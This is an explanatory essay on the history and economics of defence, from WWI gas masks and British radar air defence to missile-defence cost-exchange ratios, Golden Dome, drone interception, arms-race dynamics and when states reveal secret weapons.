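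Both sides then looked for agents that existing masks did not stop. Germany first used phosgene against the British in December 1915, but by then the British had begun treating their hoods to protect against it. In 1916 they introduced the box respirator, a face mask joined by a hose to a canister of charcoal and other absorbent materials. Chemists could then respond to a new agent by changing the canister's contents, without redesigning the mask.

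Mustard gas, which Germany introduced in July 1917, was harder to defend against because it also burned the skin and lingered on the ground. Gas casualties rose steeply, but a smaller share of them died. Among British troops, that share fell from more than one in ten in the cloud attacks of 1915–16 to fewer than one in twenty after July 1917. Masks explain only part of the fall, since mustard gas disabled far more people than it killed. The Russian army, which got good masks late, provides better evidence that they worked. By the usual estimates, it lost several times as many men to gas as the British did, though its records were poor.

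A mask protected a soldier only if he got it on in time, so armies posted sentries to watch the wind, hung gongs as alarms, and drilled their men until they could put on a mask in seconds. Masks also made fighting slow and exhausting, so gas remained useful to an attacker who could force the other side to wear them for hours.

In the 1930s the British government extended gas protection to civilians. *Spectre and Spectacle* (2023) describes how it eventually distributed gas masks to the entire population. Germany never dropped gas on British cities, so nobody learned how well the masks would have worked.

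### Was Baldwin right about the bomber?

On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told the House of Commons that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombs. "The bomber will always get through," he said. He based this on the speed of aircraft and the size of the sky, according to the text reproduced in CSIS's *A Fear for the Future* (2020), and warned that an enemy could bomb any town within reach of an aerodrome in the first five minutes of a war.

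British newspapers seldom quoted the phrase in the 1930s, according to Airminded's *It’s that quote again — II* (2019), but officials shared the fear. In 1937 they estimated that sixty days of German bombing would kill 600,000 civilians.

In *‘Despised and Neglected’?*, Alexander calls Baldwin's claim disingenuous, because Britain had already built one working air defence and was practising with another. On 13 June 1917 German Gotha bombers killed 162 people in a daylight raid on London. The government then put all of London's guns and fighters under one commander, Edward Ashmore. He placed a belt of guns east of the city with fighters behind it, and improved the telephone lines from ground observers to his operations centre. The defences turned back two raids in August, and the Gothas switched to night attacks.

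After the war Britain dismantled this system. Jordan notes in *Invented and Predicted Futures* that the country had no air defence after the Royal Air Force (RAF) disbanded one more squadron in January 1920. From 1923 the RAF rebuilt the system on Ashmore's model and tested it in exercises. The defenders intercepted half of the raids in 1927, and only nine of 57 daylight raids evaded them in 1928. In 1931 fighters intercepted 83 percent of the daylight raids on London and 46 percent of the night raids.

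These results are limited evidence of a working defence, because an intercepted raid was not necessarily shot down and the exercises were partly staged. The Spectator's *The Air Attacks on London* warned that the Air Ministry had deliberately made the 1934 exercises artificial, to test cooperation between air and ground units, and had not tried to find out whether London could be defended. The editor's introduction to a reprint of Baldwin's 1932 speech *The Air Threat* concludes that Baldwin was right, because no effective defence against bombers existed at the time.

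The RAF's 1923 plan shows why the defence would have got worse. Its main fighter zone began 35 miles inland to give fighters on the ground time to take off and climb to 14,000 feet while the bombers covered that distance. The main German bombers of 1940 flew at about 250 miles an hour and would have covered it in a little over eight minutes. The best British fighter of 1931 needed nearly that long just to climb to 20,000 feet. Listening devices could not give fighters enough extra time, since they often detected aircraft only five miles away. Baldwin was too gloomy about the bombers of 1932, but he would have been close to right about those of 1940 without a way to detect them earlier.

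Some bombers always got through. But an air force has to reuse its aircraft and crews, so a defence can work even if it stops only a few of them on each raid. A force that loses 5 percent of its strength on every raid has about 36 percent left after twenty raids, compared with about 90 percent if it loses half a percent each time.

### Five years to build a warning system

In the winter of 1934–35 the Air Ministry set up a scientific committee on air defence under Henry Tizard. It asked the radio expert Robert Watson-Watt whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that it could not, but suggested that radio waves reflected from an aircraft might reveal its position. On 26 February 1935 they used a BBC transmitter at Daventry to detect a bomber eight miles away. An account published by the Naval Submarine League says that in April the government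 provided £13,200 for further research. Two years later the researchers were detecting aircraft at 100 miles.

This was the beginning of radar, and the RAF built a line of coastal stations that became known as Chain Home. After the Munich crisis of September 1938, officials sped up the work, aiming to finish the chain by April 1939.

The initial research cost very little compared with the fighters. Hugh Dowding, who led RAF Fighter Command from July 1936, recorded the number of fighter squadrons in a despatch he wrote in 1941, *The Battle of Britain* (Dowding, 1946). When war broke out in September 1939, he had the equivalent of 34 squadrons, although the Air Staff thought home defence needed 52. Factories were delivering about two Hurricanes and two Spitfires a day. By July 1940 he had 59 squadrons, many of them tired or half-trained.

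The public knew nothing about radar. In March 1936 a member of Parliament asked Baldwin, by then prime minister again, whether better defences meant that his 1932 statement was no longer true. Hansard's *Air Defence* records his reply that there had been "valuable progress" but that describing it would not be in the public interest.

### From an echo to an interception

A radar station showed its operators an echo on a screen. It took several more steps to bring a fighter within sight of a bomber. Together, historians call these steps the Dowding system.

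Radar stations telephoned their readings to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters. Two stations often reported the same formation in slightly different places, so staff at a large map compared the reports and worked out a single track for each formation. They also had to decide whose aircraft these were. Officers from the RAF's other commands sat in the room with details of their own flights, and during 1940 British aircraft began to carry a device that altered their echo in a recognisable way.

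The filter room then sent each track by direct telephone line to the headquarters of the groups and sectors into which the country was divided. A group commander chose which sector should meet a raid and with how many fighters. The sector's controller ordered the squadrons up and steered them by radio, using a map that showed both the raid and his own fighters. Ground stations fixed the fighters' position from a signal that selected aircraft transmitted automatically for 15 seconds of every minute.

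| Part of the system | What it supplied | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Chain Home radar | Warning of aircraft over the sea, at about 80 miles on average | Detect aircraft below 1,000 feet, count large formations, or track raids inland |
| Low-level radar, from November 1939 | Warning of low-flying aircraft, at about 30 miles | Measure height accurately |
| Observer Corps | Tracks of raids inland, by eye and ear | Track accurately at night or above cloud |
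| Filter room | One track for each formation | Work without delay |
| Direction finding | Position of British fighters | Cover newer sectors, which lacked the equipment |
| Sector controller | Courses for pilots to fly | Bring them closer than the tracks allowed, so pilots still had to see the enemy |

The system needed constant practice because its information was always slightly out of date. A radar sighting took 90 seconds to appear on the group and sector maps, according to Campbell's *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’*. A bomber flying at 250 miles an hour travels about six miles in that time. In March 1940 Dowding still called radar "very capricious and unreliable", though better than nothing.

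The RAF learned to direct fighters to bombers before it had radar. Tizard's trials began in August 1936 at Biggin Hill airfield in Kent. RAF bombers acted as the enemy, and controllers received the kind of information that radar was expected to provide. When the bombers flew straight at an agreed height, fighters intercepted them on 26 of 28 runs. When the bombers could turn freely, controllers had to keep recalculating and sometimes missed them altogether. By April 1937, still without radar, controllers could bring fighters within three miles of a bomber that was changing course, height and speed in 17 of 20 trials.

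A group at the Bawdsey research station worked out how to handle radar reports. According to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, an early device for sending radar results automatically was so unreliable that the staff went back to the telephone. They developed the filter room at Bawdsey from 1937, and it took over at Fighter Command's headquarters in November 1938.

Radar was less useful to countries without such an organisation. In December 1939 a German radar station detected British bombers approaching the Heligoland Bight, but its operators could not speak to the fighters, and fewer than half of the German aircraft sent up found the bombers. At Pearl Harbor in 1941, American operators detected the Japanese aircraft about an hour before they arrived. The officer who took their call was expecting American bombers and did not pass on the warning.

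According to often-quoted figures for the Battle of Britain, in the summer and autumn of 1940, about 90 percent of fighter sorties found the enemy, while 30 to 50 percent had counted as good without such guidance. On those figures, the system had roughly the same effect as doubling the number of fighters. These rates are not comparable with those from the exercises, which measured the share of raids that fighters met rather than the share of sorties that found the enemy. Dowding himself claimed only interceptions on "a good percentage of occasions by day".

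Germany gave up mass daylight bombing because of its losses, but accounts differ on how close the battle was. Alexander cites John Ferris, who thinks that years of preparation made it a walk-over. Dowding called the situation critical in the extreme because most of his squadrons had become little more than training units. They can both be right, since the system for finding bombers worked well but the supply of trained pilots nearly ran out.

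### What the Germans knew

German intelligence knew that Britain had radar, and itself had full details of Ashmore's system from the First World War, but it did not connect the two. Its report of 16 July 1940 on the RAF omitted the control system. Another, on 7 August, mentioned it only to suggest that it would tie fighters to their sectors and make them less able to deal with large raids.

Because of this misjudgment, the Germans did not keep up their attacks on radar stations, even after putting several out of action for a time. Most sector control rooms were brick buildings above ground, but the Germans left most of them alone because they did not know their purpose. The bomb that destroyed the one at Biggin Hill on 31 August hit it by chance.

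The Germans also listened to the radio orders. Pilots could not look up a complicated code in the air, so controllers used simple words, with "angels" for height in thousands of feet. When Dowding realised the Germans were using this information, he had controllers understate the height, so that "angels 18" meant 21,000 feet. More than once, German fighters arrived to dive on a British patrol and were attacked from above.

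Britain kept the most important part of its defence secret even though the radar masts on its coast were in plain view. As with Enigma, Germany had much of the evidence but underestimated its importance.

### The night bombing of 1940–41

The system lost most of its advantage after dark. From 7 September 1940 German bombers attacked London at night, missing only one night in the next eight weeks. Sholto Douglas, who replaced Dowding in November, reported in *Air Operations by Fighter Command* (Douglas, 1948) that the defences had claimed only 79 night bombers in September and October, or about half a percent of German sorties. When nearly 500 aircraft bombed Coventry on 14 November, British fighters flew more than 120 sorties and shot down none of them.

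At night, radar still gave warning over the sea, but inland the Observer Corps could track bombers only by engine noise. Searchlights also relied on sound and became ineffective once the bombers flew above 12,000 feet. By day, a pilot whose controller brought him within three miles of a bomber could usually see it, but at night he could not.

Watson-Watt had warned in February 1936 that success by day would drive an enemy to attack at night or through cloud. His team began work on a radar small enough to fit in an aircraft. This radar had a range of at most three and a half miles, so someone on the ground still had to guide the fighter close to the bomber and to the same height. A new kind of ground radar, which showed the bomber and the fighter on one screen, arrived early in 1941. In March the defences claimed 43 night bombers, half of them shot down by fighters.

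On the night of 10 May 1941, British pilots and gun crews claimed to have shot down 28 of more than 500 bombers over London, or about 5 percent, ten times the rate of the previous autumn. Good visibility helped a lot, since pilots of single-engined fighters, who had to find bombers by eye, claimed 19 of the 28. The heavy raids then stopped, mainly because Germany moved its bombers east to attack the Soviet Union. Douglas, the head of Fighter Command, was confident that he would soon have inflicted losses too heavy for the raids to continue, but he acknowledged that losses had not yet reached that level.

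Britain's defences also reduced the harm without shooting bombers down. A special RAF unit interfered with the radio beams that German crews used to find their targets, and Douglas credited it with deflecting a great many bombers. Dowding wrote that on some nights up to 60 percent of the bombers approaching London from the south turned back at the edge of the gunfire.

British civilian deaths in December 1940 came to 3,793, or about 120 a day. The 1937 estimate had implied 10,000 a day. The defences destroyed too few bombers to explain most of that difference, and the forecasters had greatly exaggerated what bombing would do.

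### Why these defences worked

Success depended on how much warning the defender had compared with D, the time needed to field the defence. Basic gas masks took only weeks to produce, so the British army could begin after the first attack. Radar defences against day and night raids each took about five years. Work on the daytime defence began in February 1935, and the defence was ready for the summer of 1940. Work on the night defence began a year later, had a lower priority, and produced substantial results only in March 1941, six months after the night raids on London began.

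A defence also works only if the target can be protected. Gas masks covered the lungs and eyes, which was enough until armies began using mustard gas, which also burns the skin. Nobody could armour a city, but people could take shelter if they knew when to. Dowding's headquarters tracked enemy raids and used the tracks to warn some 130 districts separately. It sounded the sirens only where bombers were roughly fifteen minutes away, so people elsewhere could keep working.

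Equipment was of little use to people who had not practised with it. At the end of 1940 Tizard attributed the poor results of airborne radar to "lack of training, maintenance and good engineering, not to lack of science". The RAF also had scientists at Fighter Command's headquarters who studied how the system performed and improved it. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) found no equivalent in the German armed forces.

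Gas masks were cheap enough to give to every soldier and later to every civilian, but guns and fighters cost too much for that and had to be shared out. Dowding complained that arguments over where to put too few guns took up a disproportionate amount of his time. In May 1940, after Britain had lost 250 Hurricanes in ten days, he persuaded the War Cabinet to stop sending fighters to France except to cover the final evacuation. Alexander thinks Britain's defensive strategy helped to win the Battle of Britain but also contributed to the fall of France.

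Finally, both defences could improve during the fighting because no single attack was decisive. Douglas thought a second heavy raid on Coventry soon after the first might have created a serious situation, but the Germans bombed London the next night.

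## Missile defence and the cost of stopping each attack

The air defences of 1940 could wear down bombers over repeated raids, but a missile flies only once, so a missile defence has to stop most incoming missiles at the first attempt. Whether a country can afford this depends largely on the cost-exchange ratio, which is the defender's cost of stopping one more attack divided by the attacker's cost of making it. If stopping one more missile costs $60 million and building it costs $20 million, the ratio is 3, and the attacker can keep up by spending a third as much as the defender.

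Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, made this ratio a condition for building any missile defence. Reagan had started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down Soviet missiles that critics called Star Wars. Nitze set out his criteria in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* summarises. Arms Control Wonk (2010) lists them as feasibility, survivability and cost-effectiveness at the margin. Survivability meant that the defence could withstand a direct attack, so that an enemy would not be tempted to strike it first. Cost-effectiveness at the margin meant that adding defences had to be cheaper than adding offensive weapons, so the ratio had to be below 1. TIME quoted Nitze as saying that if the new technologies failed these tests, "we are not about to deploy them".

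The words "at the margin" exclude money already spent on research and radars, because an attacker deciding whether to build one more missile cares only about what the defender must add in response. But the criterion makes sense only if the two sides have similar budgets, as the superpowers roughly did. The American economy is hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, so the United States could afford to keep up even if stopping each missile costs several times more than building it.

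People disagreed from the start about how the cost of countermeasures would compare with the cost of missile defence. A Soviet source said in 1985 that effective countermeasures would cost 1 to 2 percent of what SDI cost. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* replied that countermeasures would be more expensive and less effective than critics claimed, and that technology would keep changing the costs.

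### How many warheads get through

Suppose the defender fires k interceptors at each warhead, and each one has a probability p of destroying it, whatever happens to the others. A single interceptor misses with probability 1 − p. The warhead gets through only if all k of them miss, and the probabilities of independent events multiply, so

chance that a warhead gets through = (1 − p)^k

If N warheads arrive, N(1 − p)^k get through on average. The chance that none gets through is (1 − (1 − p)^k)^N.

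Suppose an attacker launches 100 missiles with one warhead each. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised February 2025) gives realistic prices. The interceptors that now protect the United States cost about $70 million each. They destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests, so let p be 0.55. One more intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) costs an attacker about $20 million, judging by the American Minuteman III, so the 100 missiles cost about $2 billion.

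| Interceptors per warhead | Warheads that get through, on average | Chance that none gets through | Cost of interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | almost zero | $7 billion |
| 2 | 20 | almost zero | $14 billion |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 percent | $28 billion |
| 6 | 0.8 | 43 percent | $42 billion |
| 8 | 0.2 | 85 percent | $56 billion |
| 10 | 0.03 | 97 percent | $70 billion |

Each hundred interceptors costs the same, but the first hundred stop 55 warheads and the fourth hundred stop only five. With four interceptors per warhead, each extra missile costs the attacker $20 million, and the defender must spend another $280 million to keep the same protection, a cost-exchange ratio of 14.

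A defender does much better if it can see the result of each shot before firing the next. If it fired up to four interceptors at each warhead and stopped after a hit, it would use 1.74 per warhead on average, and the ratio would fall to about 6. But the United States has never tested its system this way, and the American Physical Society group doubted that the system's sensors could reliably confirm that a warhead had been destroyed.

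Twenty tests are also too few to estimate p precisely. Eleven successes are consistent with values of p from about 0.32 to 0.77. With four interceptors per warhead, an average of 21 of the 100 warheads would get through if p were 0.32, and fewer than one if it were 0.77.

### Decoys and shared failures

An ICBM warhead spends 20 to 30 minutes in space, where there is no air to slow light objects. A metal-coated balloon therefore follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and the attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon.

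Suppose each missile in the example also releases nine balloons that the defender cannot tell from the warhead. Without balloons, 400 interceptors would let four warheads through, but now they face 1,000 objects. If the defender fires one interceptor at each of 400 objects chosen at random, the interceptors stop 22 warheads and 78 get through. Restoring the original protection would take 4,000 interceptors costing $280 billion. The cost-exchange ratio would rise to about 140, because the balloons add very little to the attacker's costs.

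The formula also assumes that each interceptor fails independently of the others. Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance that a shared fault, such as a design flaw, makes every interceptor miss. The defender then lets through about four warheads nine times out of ten, as before, and all 100 one time in ten. The average is about 14, and adding more interceptors cannot bring it below ten.

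In November 2017, Houthi forces in Yemen fired a missile at Riyadh's airport. The Saudi battery fired five Patriot interceptors, and the warhead flew over all of them. The interceptors may have failed for a shared reason. If each had had an independent 50 percent chance of hitting, all five would have missed only about 3 percent of the time. One case cannot prove a common cause, but it is a reason to be cautious about multiplying probabilities as if interceptors fail independently.

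### The American interceptors

The American Physical Society group examined only whether existing or proposed systems could protect the United States from one North Korean ICBM, or from ten launched in quick succession, within the next 15 years. It left out the larger and more advanced Russian and Chinese forces. Even so, it concluded that American capabilities were low and would probably stay low. By its count, the United States had spent more than $400 billion on missile defence since 1957.

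The Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only system that now protects the continental United States against ICBMs. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Each carries a "kill vehicle" about 1.4 metres long, which steers into the warhead's path and destroys it by collision. The plan is to fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. At four per object, a single missile carrying one warhead and ten convincing decoys could use up all 44.

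Official and independent counts of the tests differ slightly. The U.S. Department of Defense (2018) recorded ten successes in 18 attempts. Another test succeeded in March 2019, when the Missile Defense Agency fired two interceptors at one ICBM-class target (Wasserbly, *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*). Janes reported the interception of a shorter-range target in December 2023. These bring the total to 12 successes in 20 attempts, one success more than the American Physical Society counts.

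The test conditions matter more than that one result. Only two tests used targets with the range of an ICBM. In every successful test, the agency chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark sky. Where the agency used decoys, it made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. It has never tested the system against several missiles at once. Tests cost $200 million to $300 million each, and the agency also regards successful ones as a message to potential enemies, so it has little incentive to make them harder. A p of 0.55 is therefore probably too high for a real attack.

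The Pentagon's testing office is more favourable, and judged that the full system had demonstrated that it could defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The two judgements differ mainly over how good North Korea's decoys would be. American intelligence agencies expected as early as 1999 that new missile powers would have countermeasures by the time they tested ICBMs. North Korea could also interfere with the defence without decoys by setting off a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere, which would leave radars unable to track objects in or behind a region hundreds of kilometres wide.

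A replacement interceptor will carry several kill vehicles, which would help against decoys by letting the defender hit more objects. The Pentagon expected to pay $18 billion for 31 interceptors, including development, or more than half a billion dollars each. In August, Defense One (2026) reported that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, was aiming to field the interceptor by 2030, two years later than the date in the American Physical Society's study.

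### Golden Dome

American policy had long been to defend only against small arsenals such as North Korea's. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a far larger defence, now called Golden Dome. *The "Golden Dome"*, a 2026 talk to physicists, calls this an important departure.

Much of the plan depends on interceptors in orbit. They would attack a missile while its engines were still burning, before it could release any decoys. This phase lasts three to five minutes, so an interceptor has to be close by. Satellites can pass over any country, but they keep moving, so at any moment most of them are too far from a given launch site to reach the missile in time.

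The American Physical Society group estimated that stopping one North Korean liquid-fuelled missile would take at least 400 orbiting interceptors, and that stopping ten launched together would take about 4,000. Allowing 30 seconds to decide whether to fire raises the number for ten missiles to 5,500. North Korea's newer solid-fuelled missile burns out sooner, so stopping ten of those would take about 16,000 interceptors, or 36,000 with the same 30 seconds. The number of interceptors grows in proportion to the number of missiles launched together, so the tenth missile costs the defender as much as the first. The group put the defender's cost at about 1,000 times the attacker's. It also noted that the price of reaching orbit had fallen twentyfold, which might cut the total cost tenfold or more. This supports Heritage's point that costs change, but after a tenfold cut the defender would still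 spend about 100 times as much as the attacker.

In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a defence matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the 7,800 space interceptors account for more than 60 percent of that and could engage only ten targets at once. Without them, the system would cost $448 billion, Defense One (2026) reported. The difference of about $740 billion works out to $74 billion for each missile in a salvo of ten, thousands of times what a missile costs. This comparison is a little unfair because the interceptors would also be meant to stop hypersonic gliders. Even with them, the system would probably fail against an all-out attack, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says*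 (2026).

The administration's own figure is far lower. Trump announced $175 billion in May 2025, and General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, later raised this to $185 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). The two estimates cover different things because the administration had published no design, and the budget office priced what the order seemed to require. Novelly (2026), in *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*, reports that Guetlein's office first briefed the budget office only five days before a Senate hearing on 29 September. At the hearing, Senator Angus King said that nationwide coverage appeared to be "not in the cards" and asked who would be protected.

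Guetlein has said that he will not put the space interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable. Dropping them would remove most of the gap between the cost estimates, but it would also remove the layer that could attack missiles before they release decoys. Affordability is also a weaker test than Nitze's, because a system can stay within its budget and still lose to an enemy who can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can stop them.

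### Rockets and drones

On the night of 13 April 2024, Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles and some 200 drones and cruise missiles at Israel. About half of the ballistic missiles failed on their own. Of the remaining 60 or so, around ten hit their targets and perhaps another ten landed well away from them, which suggests that Israel and the United States intercepted 60 to 80 percent. The targets were mostly air bases, and the damage was slight. If the ten missiles that hit had instead carried nuclear warheads to cities, the same interception rate would have been a disastrous failure.

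This is why the chance of stopping every warhead matters so much in nuclear defence, and why nuclear states rely on the threat of retaliation. Partial defence still has value, since stopping 96 warheads out of 100 would save millions of lives. But the attacker can cheaply undo the gain by adding missiles or decoys.

Against ordinary explosives, firing an interceptor is worthwhile if the expected damage from the attack, multiplied by the interceptor's chance of stopping it, is more than the interceptor costs. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million. If it has a 90 percent chance of stopping an Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone that is about to destroy a $10 million transformer, firing saves $5 million on average, even though the drone costs only some tens of thousands of dollars.

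That calculation works for a single night, but in a long war stocks run out and the cost-exchange ratio matters again. In June 2025 Iran fired roughly 550 ballistic missiles at Israel in twelve days, and Israel's defence ministry said its defences had stopped 86 percent. The United States reportedly helped by firing more than 100 THAAD interceptors, perhaps a quarter of its stock, when it was buying about a dozen a year. After giving warning, Iran also fired 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar, and the defenders shot down 13. In May 2026 the Associated Press' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) credited Israel's layered defences with a key role in the new war with Iran.

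Defenders have two main ways to make their interceptors last. One is to ignore attacks that will do no harm. Israel's Iron Dome system predicts where each short-range rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. It reportedly stops 80 to 90 percent of the rockets it engages but only 40 to 45 percent of those launched. The other is to use cheaper interceptors. Ukraine sometimes faces hundreds of Russian drones in a night, and besides guns and jamming it uses small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. The cost-exchange ratio for these drones is well below 1, even if it takes several to bring down one Shahed.

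Ukraine has no such cheap defence against ballistic missiles. The share it intercepted reportedly fell from 37 percent in August 2025 to 6 percent in September, after Russia changed how the missiles manoeuvred near their targets. The monthly numbers are small and vary widely, but a drop that large suggests that a modest change by the attacker made a very expensive defence much less effective. An interception rate measured in one month, or against one enemy, is therefore a poor guide to later months or other enemies.

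### When both sides spend more

The examples so far mostly vary what one side buys, but in an arms race both sides spend more. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that for some kinds of conflict, matching growth in both sides' spending favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

The simplest case is software. Suppose a program has N vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could use. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and repairs D. If both search at random, the defender misses a share 1 − D/N, so the attacker is left with A(1 − D/N) vulnerabilities that still work. If there are 100 vulnerabilities and each side finds ten, the attacker is left with nine. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has nine again, and if both find all 100, the attacker has none.

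The same pattern appears in their model of a ground invasion. Small armies leave gaps in a long front, and an attacker can mass its troops at one of them, but large enough armies leave no gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce it:

- a defender who fully covers one point stops the attack there;
- with enough spending, the defender can fully cover every point;
- with less spending, the attacker can find a point where the defender is weak;
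- the attack fails overall if it fails everywhere, and does real harm if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition. In their model of an attack on a ship, the number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A), where A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor hits, and Q the chance that a missile that gets past the interceptors hits the ship. This is the leak-through formula again, with D/A as the number of interceptors per missile. If both sides double their forces, D/A stays the same and twice as many missiles get through. In the earlier example, 400 interceptors let about four of 100 warheads through, and 800 would let about eight of 200 through. The defender could avoid this only by filling every path with interceptors, which would get in one another's way.

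Defensive drones might be different because they could hover around a target, coordinate their movements and attack one incoming drone after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it plausible but far from certain that a large enough swarm could block every route to the target. Ukraine's interceptor drones can stop other drones cheaply, but they mostly chase single targets, so their success does not show whether a swarm could do this.

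The software result depends on the assumptions that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new vulnerabilities in the meantime, and that finding them takes the same effort throughout. These may not hold. Two sides using similar automated tools would tend to find the same vulnerabilities, which helps the defender. Steadily adding new code helps the attacker, because the defender may never find nearly all the vulnerabilities. The model also treats a vulnerability as gone once the defender has found it, though in practice someone has to write the patch and users have to install it. Better tools could therefore make software less safe for years before they make it safer, and the model cannot be used to predict when the improvement would begin.

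### Does defence provoke more offence?

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain almost undefended against each other's missiles. Each could protect two sites, reduced to one in 1974, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The reasoning was that if one side built a defence that stopped half of the other's warheads, the other could double its warheads, usually for less money. Both would then have spent more without being any safer. Planners would also respond early, preparing for the defence they feared in 20 years, because new weapons take a decade or more to develop and must stay useful for another decade.

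Soviet officials made this threat openly about SDI. A week after Nitze's speech, Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, noted that Soviet officials were doing everything they could to argue that SDI would force them to build more ICBMs. They had an interest in saying so, since they wanted to stop the programme.

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build its defence against North Korea and similar states. Vladimir Putin later announced several weapons meant to get around American defences, including gliding warheads, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. China began building what appear to be hundreds of new missile silos. The American Physical Society group sees these developments as a new arms race and thinks American missile defence contributes to it.

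Trachtenberg (2025), in *Defending America*, points out that American policy barely changed after 2002. Later administrations deliberately avoided defences that could stop Russian or Chinese missiles, partly because they believed both countries would then become more cooperative. They did not, so restraint evidently was not enough. The treaty did not stop the growth of offensive forces either. Each superpower eventually deployed more than 10,000 strategic warheads, many of them after 1972. However, Russian and Chinese planners had reasons to doubt that American restraint would last, because Congress removed the word "limited" from the purpose of American missile defence in 2016 and the navy planned to have 60 ships able to carry interceptors.

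The kinds of weapons Russia built are better evidence that missile defence provoked a response than the number of Chinese silos is. A country has little reason to pay for a nuclear-powered underwater drone unless it worries that defences will stop its ordinary missiles. China's silos could also be a response to American offensive weapons, which might destroy Chinese missiles on the ground.

But those two fears are connected, because even a small defence works best against the few missiles that survive a first strike. China had 112 mobile ICBMs, according to the American Physical Society. If a surprise attack destroyed 90 percent of them, 11 would be left, and the 44 American interceptors could engage each of those four times. With a p of 0.55 and no decoys, there would be about a 63 percent chance that none got through. No careful American planner would rely on those assumptions, but a Chinese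 planner might be unwilling to assume they are wrong, and can solve the problem by building more missiles.

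## Why deterrence requires disclosure

A weapon that stays secret cannot deter, because it does not change anyone's plans. Chinese planners can respond to the 44 American interceptors because the United States publishes how many it has. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) quotes President Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, as saying there was "no deterrence in a black program", meaning a secret one.

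*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates the problem with a secret deterrent using the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but has not yet told anyone. The real Soviet Union later built Perimetr, a system for launching its missiles even if an attack had killed its leaders, and kept it secret for years. Mahnken treats this secrecy as the same mistake. But Perimetr may still have been useful as a secret, because leaders who trusted it would have had less reason to rush a launch on an uncertain warning.

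Secrecy about a weapon can also lead an opponent to unknowingly take risks. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and a senior officer on board talked him out of it.

### Brodie's rules for revealing a weapon

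Revealing a weapon lets opponents prepare for it, so Brodie's 1953 article put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to reveal one. His main test was how quickly an opponent could counter the weapon. A state should almost never display a weapon that an opponent could soon counter, however well it works. It can more safely display one that greatly adds to the state's power and is hard to counter, such as an atomic bomb or a long-range rocket.

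He allowed two unlikely exceptions. A defender might reveal a simple device to unsettle an attacker who was counting on a quick victory, because even a few months' delay could help avoid the war. An aggressor might reveal one to win a single dispute before the other side could respond. He thought Germany was right to keep its magnetic mine secret in 1939, since the mine would not have made the difference between war and peace.

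His other rules concern timing, audience and method:

- Disclosure impresses more and costs less as a weapon moves from prototype to production to large numbers.
- It has more effect in a tense period than in a quiet one.
- The weapon has to matter in the overall strategic situation, however well it performs by itself.
- It may frighten allies and the public more than the opponent, or its main use may be to reassure them.
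- Officials should reveal a weapon deliberately and for a purpose, and never by accident.

Brodie thought that once an opponent knows a weapon exists, a state can say much more about it with little harm. He had seen security officers ignore this. In 1943 the US Navy let him mention radar in one printing of a book on naval strategy, then made him remove the references from a later one, even though Germany was using radar itself.

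The rule about the strategic situation is the hardest to apply. Brodie gave the example that a fast long-range bomber would impress the Soviet Union much more than a nuclear-powered submarine. Seven years later the United States put nuclear missiles on a submarine, and such submarines became the hardest part of its deterrent to destroy.

### What a state can afford to reveal

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, asked when states reveal a capability that may stop working once a rival understands it. A tank still works after a rival has heard of it, but a software attack may not, because the rival can patch the vulnerability. In their theory, the decision depends on whether the owner has another way to do the same job and how easily the rival can fix its weakness.

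| | Rival can fix its weakness quickly | Rival would need a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Owner has no substitute | Hide it | Depends on the case |
| Owner has substitutes | Depends on the case | Reveal it if there is something to gain |

Their main evidence is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s these submarines had to come close to the United States because their missiles had a short range, and the US Navy was good at following them. In the *International Security* podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long explains that tracking them gave the United States a warning of major war that it could hardly get in any other way. American officials also thought the Soviet navy could easily fix the weakness, so they kept the tracking secret. John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, revealed it to the Soviet Union, which then built longer-range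 missiles and kept its submarines nearer home, where it could protect them.

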